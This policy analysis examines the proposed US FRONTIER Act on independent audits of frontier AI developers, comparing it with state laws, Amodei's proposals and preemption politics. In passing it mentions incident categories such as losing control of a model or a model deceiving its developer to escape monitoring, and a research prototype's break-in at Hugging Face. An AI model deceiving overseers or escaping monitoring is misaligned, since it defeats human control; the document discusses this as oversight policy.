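Verifiers would have a right of access to systems, staff and unredacted records, as far as the assessment reasonably requires. Anthropic's agreement with METR puts whole categories of material off limits, while the bill lets a developer impose only reasonable security and confidentiality rules. The verifier would send its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The public would get a redacted version with an explanation of the redactions. The Under Secretary could see everything and rule on whether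 a redaction was too broad. A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

Verifiers would apply a loose standard, one that few regulators would accept for an aircraft. A developer has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Suppose a model is likely to bring $200 billion of benefits and has a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model could pass.

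A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk could not block the model itself, but would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

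When the Secretary could act would depend on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of certain kinds of mass harm. Read literally, these definitions require the risk to be present but allow the harm to be some way off, which would let the Secretary act early. A developer would surely argue in court that "imminent" means more than that.

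Developers would also have to report "critical safety incidents", and the forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* points out that three of the four kinds require no harm. It also notes that the bill cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The four kinds include losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

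The right of entry would take effect slowly. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until September to write the licensing rules. Even if the first licence came that month, the largest developers could wait until September 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until March 2029. Pachocki expects fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so they could come before the first report.

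### What Amodei wants from a law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for mandatory testing and explained why he had not done so earlier. He thought that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required disclosure. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough to justify an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

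Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body authorised by one. The government could then block or reverse a model's release, but only because of those four risks and with protections against political favouritism.

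No test can establish that an AI model will never deceive its developer, whereas an aviation regulator can test a wing against a known load. The agency would therefore often have to decide on ambiguous evidence, and the law would have to specify who bears the burden of proof. Amodei wrote that a model should not be on the market if it fails to meet high standards of safety, which suggests that the developer bears it. The FRONTIER Act puts it on the government. But the bill extends to internal use and development, while the power Amodei described in June covered only deployment and so would not have applied to the research prototype behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

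Amodei's November essay widened the proposal to five principles. He now wants a law to make developers assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI improves AI, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slow frontier development as a whole. SB 53 already covers much of the risk assessment, and Illinois will require audits. The FRONTIER Act's continuing assessment would come close to making embedded evaluators compulsory at the largest companies. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced limits the speed of development, so the waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose would be new.

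### Too few auditors

With only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, a law could require more audits than they can competently perform. The FRONTIER Act therefore delays the duty to hire a verifier until the government has licensed one with capacity for a new client. Verifiers could also subcontract specialised work, such as tests for biological risks, while remaining responsible for the result. Illinois gives all developers until 2028, and the European code excuses a developer that has looked for an evaluator and not found one.

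In Europe and under the federal bill, a developer can proceed without an outside evaluation if there is a shortage of evaluators. That gives developers little reason to end the shortage. If they instead had to delay a release until an evaluator was available, every large developer would want to pay to train more evaluators, though a small group of evaluators could then delay releases across the whole industry.

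Fear of lawsuits could also keep auditors away, since no research nonprofit could pay for a billion-dollar disaster that it had failed to foresee. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from claims over such disasters, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. SB 813 would instead protect the developer. Immunity would give a verifier one less reason to be careful, but the verifier could still lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which would give it a strong reason to report problems in writing.

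### A regulator under the industry's influence

Critics of pacing fear that large companies will use a regulator to keep out newcomers. Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. The bill's spending thresholds support his claim, since a company would need a yearly audit only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

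A regulator could also be too lenient with the companies it oversees. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. As training methods improve, more dangerous models would fall below even a fixed computing threshold, and a lenient official could speed this up by raising it. The largest developers would also choose their own verifiers from the licensed list, though the Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one.

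Only the Secretary of Commerce could use the emergency power. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. A president could press the Secretary to spare a favoured company or punish one that had criticised the president. Written findings, expiry dates and judicial review would make punishment harder, but they would not prevent the Secretary from sparing a company by declining to issue an order.

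### One document for the law and another for use

Thezvi's worry about Anthropic's separate compliance framework applies to any law that requires companies to write their own rules. If a developer actually made its decisions under a different policy, a yearly compliance audit would produce a good report on the framework without examining that policy.

The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and having verifiers examine the largest developers' practices as well as their published text. Developers below the top tier would face only the minimum requirements and the compliance audit, so thezvi's objection still largely applies to them. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 address the objection only by penalizing companies that break their own published rules, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

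### Federal law and stricter states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. For the largest developers, the federal duties would mostly be stronger than the state duties they replaced, but some smaller developers would be exempt. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI in three years would need a safety framework under SB 53 but not under the federal bill.

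The case for a single national rule comes mainly from the technology industry. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses most. This argument applies better to AI law in general than to frontier audits, because no small business trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. CCIA has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

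Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel as Schruers that federal law should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His bill on safety plans and incident reports did not pass Utah's Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

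The midterm elections have changed the federal proposal. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would override only weaker state laws, which is known as floor preemption. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits related to recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

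A federal floor would leave Illinois's audit requirements in force if they were stricter than the federal ones, but someone would have to decide what counts as stricter. A state law might give auditors more access than the federal law does, but also give developers more time to report incidents. A court could treat the whole state law as weaker, or compare the two laws clause by clause.

In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte told Saxena (2026) that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December. Any bill that has not passed by January, including the proposed ban on superintelligence, will have to start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to decide which bills get hearings, call executives to testify and pass an audit law in the House without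 Republican votes. In the Senate, they will still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Democrats would be 31 representatives and 11 senators short. An audit requirement close to the accord he signed may therefore have a better chance than a power to stop releases. Trump cannot veto state laws, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If Congress stalls, the next audit requirement may come from a state.
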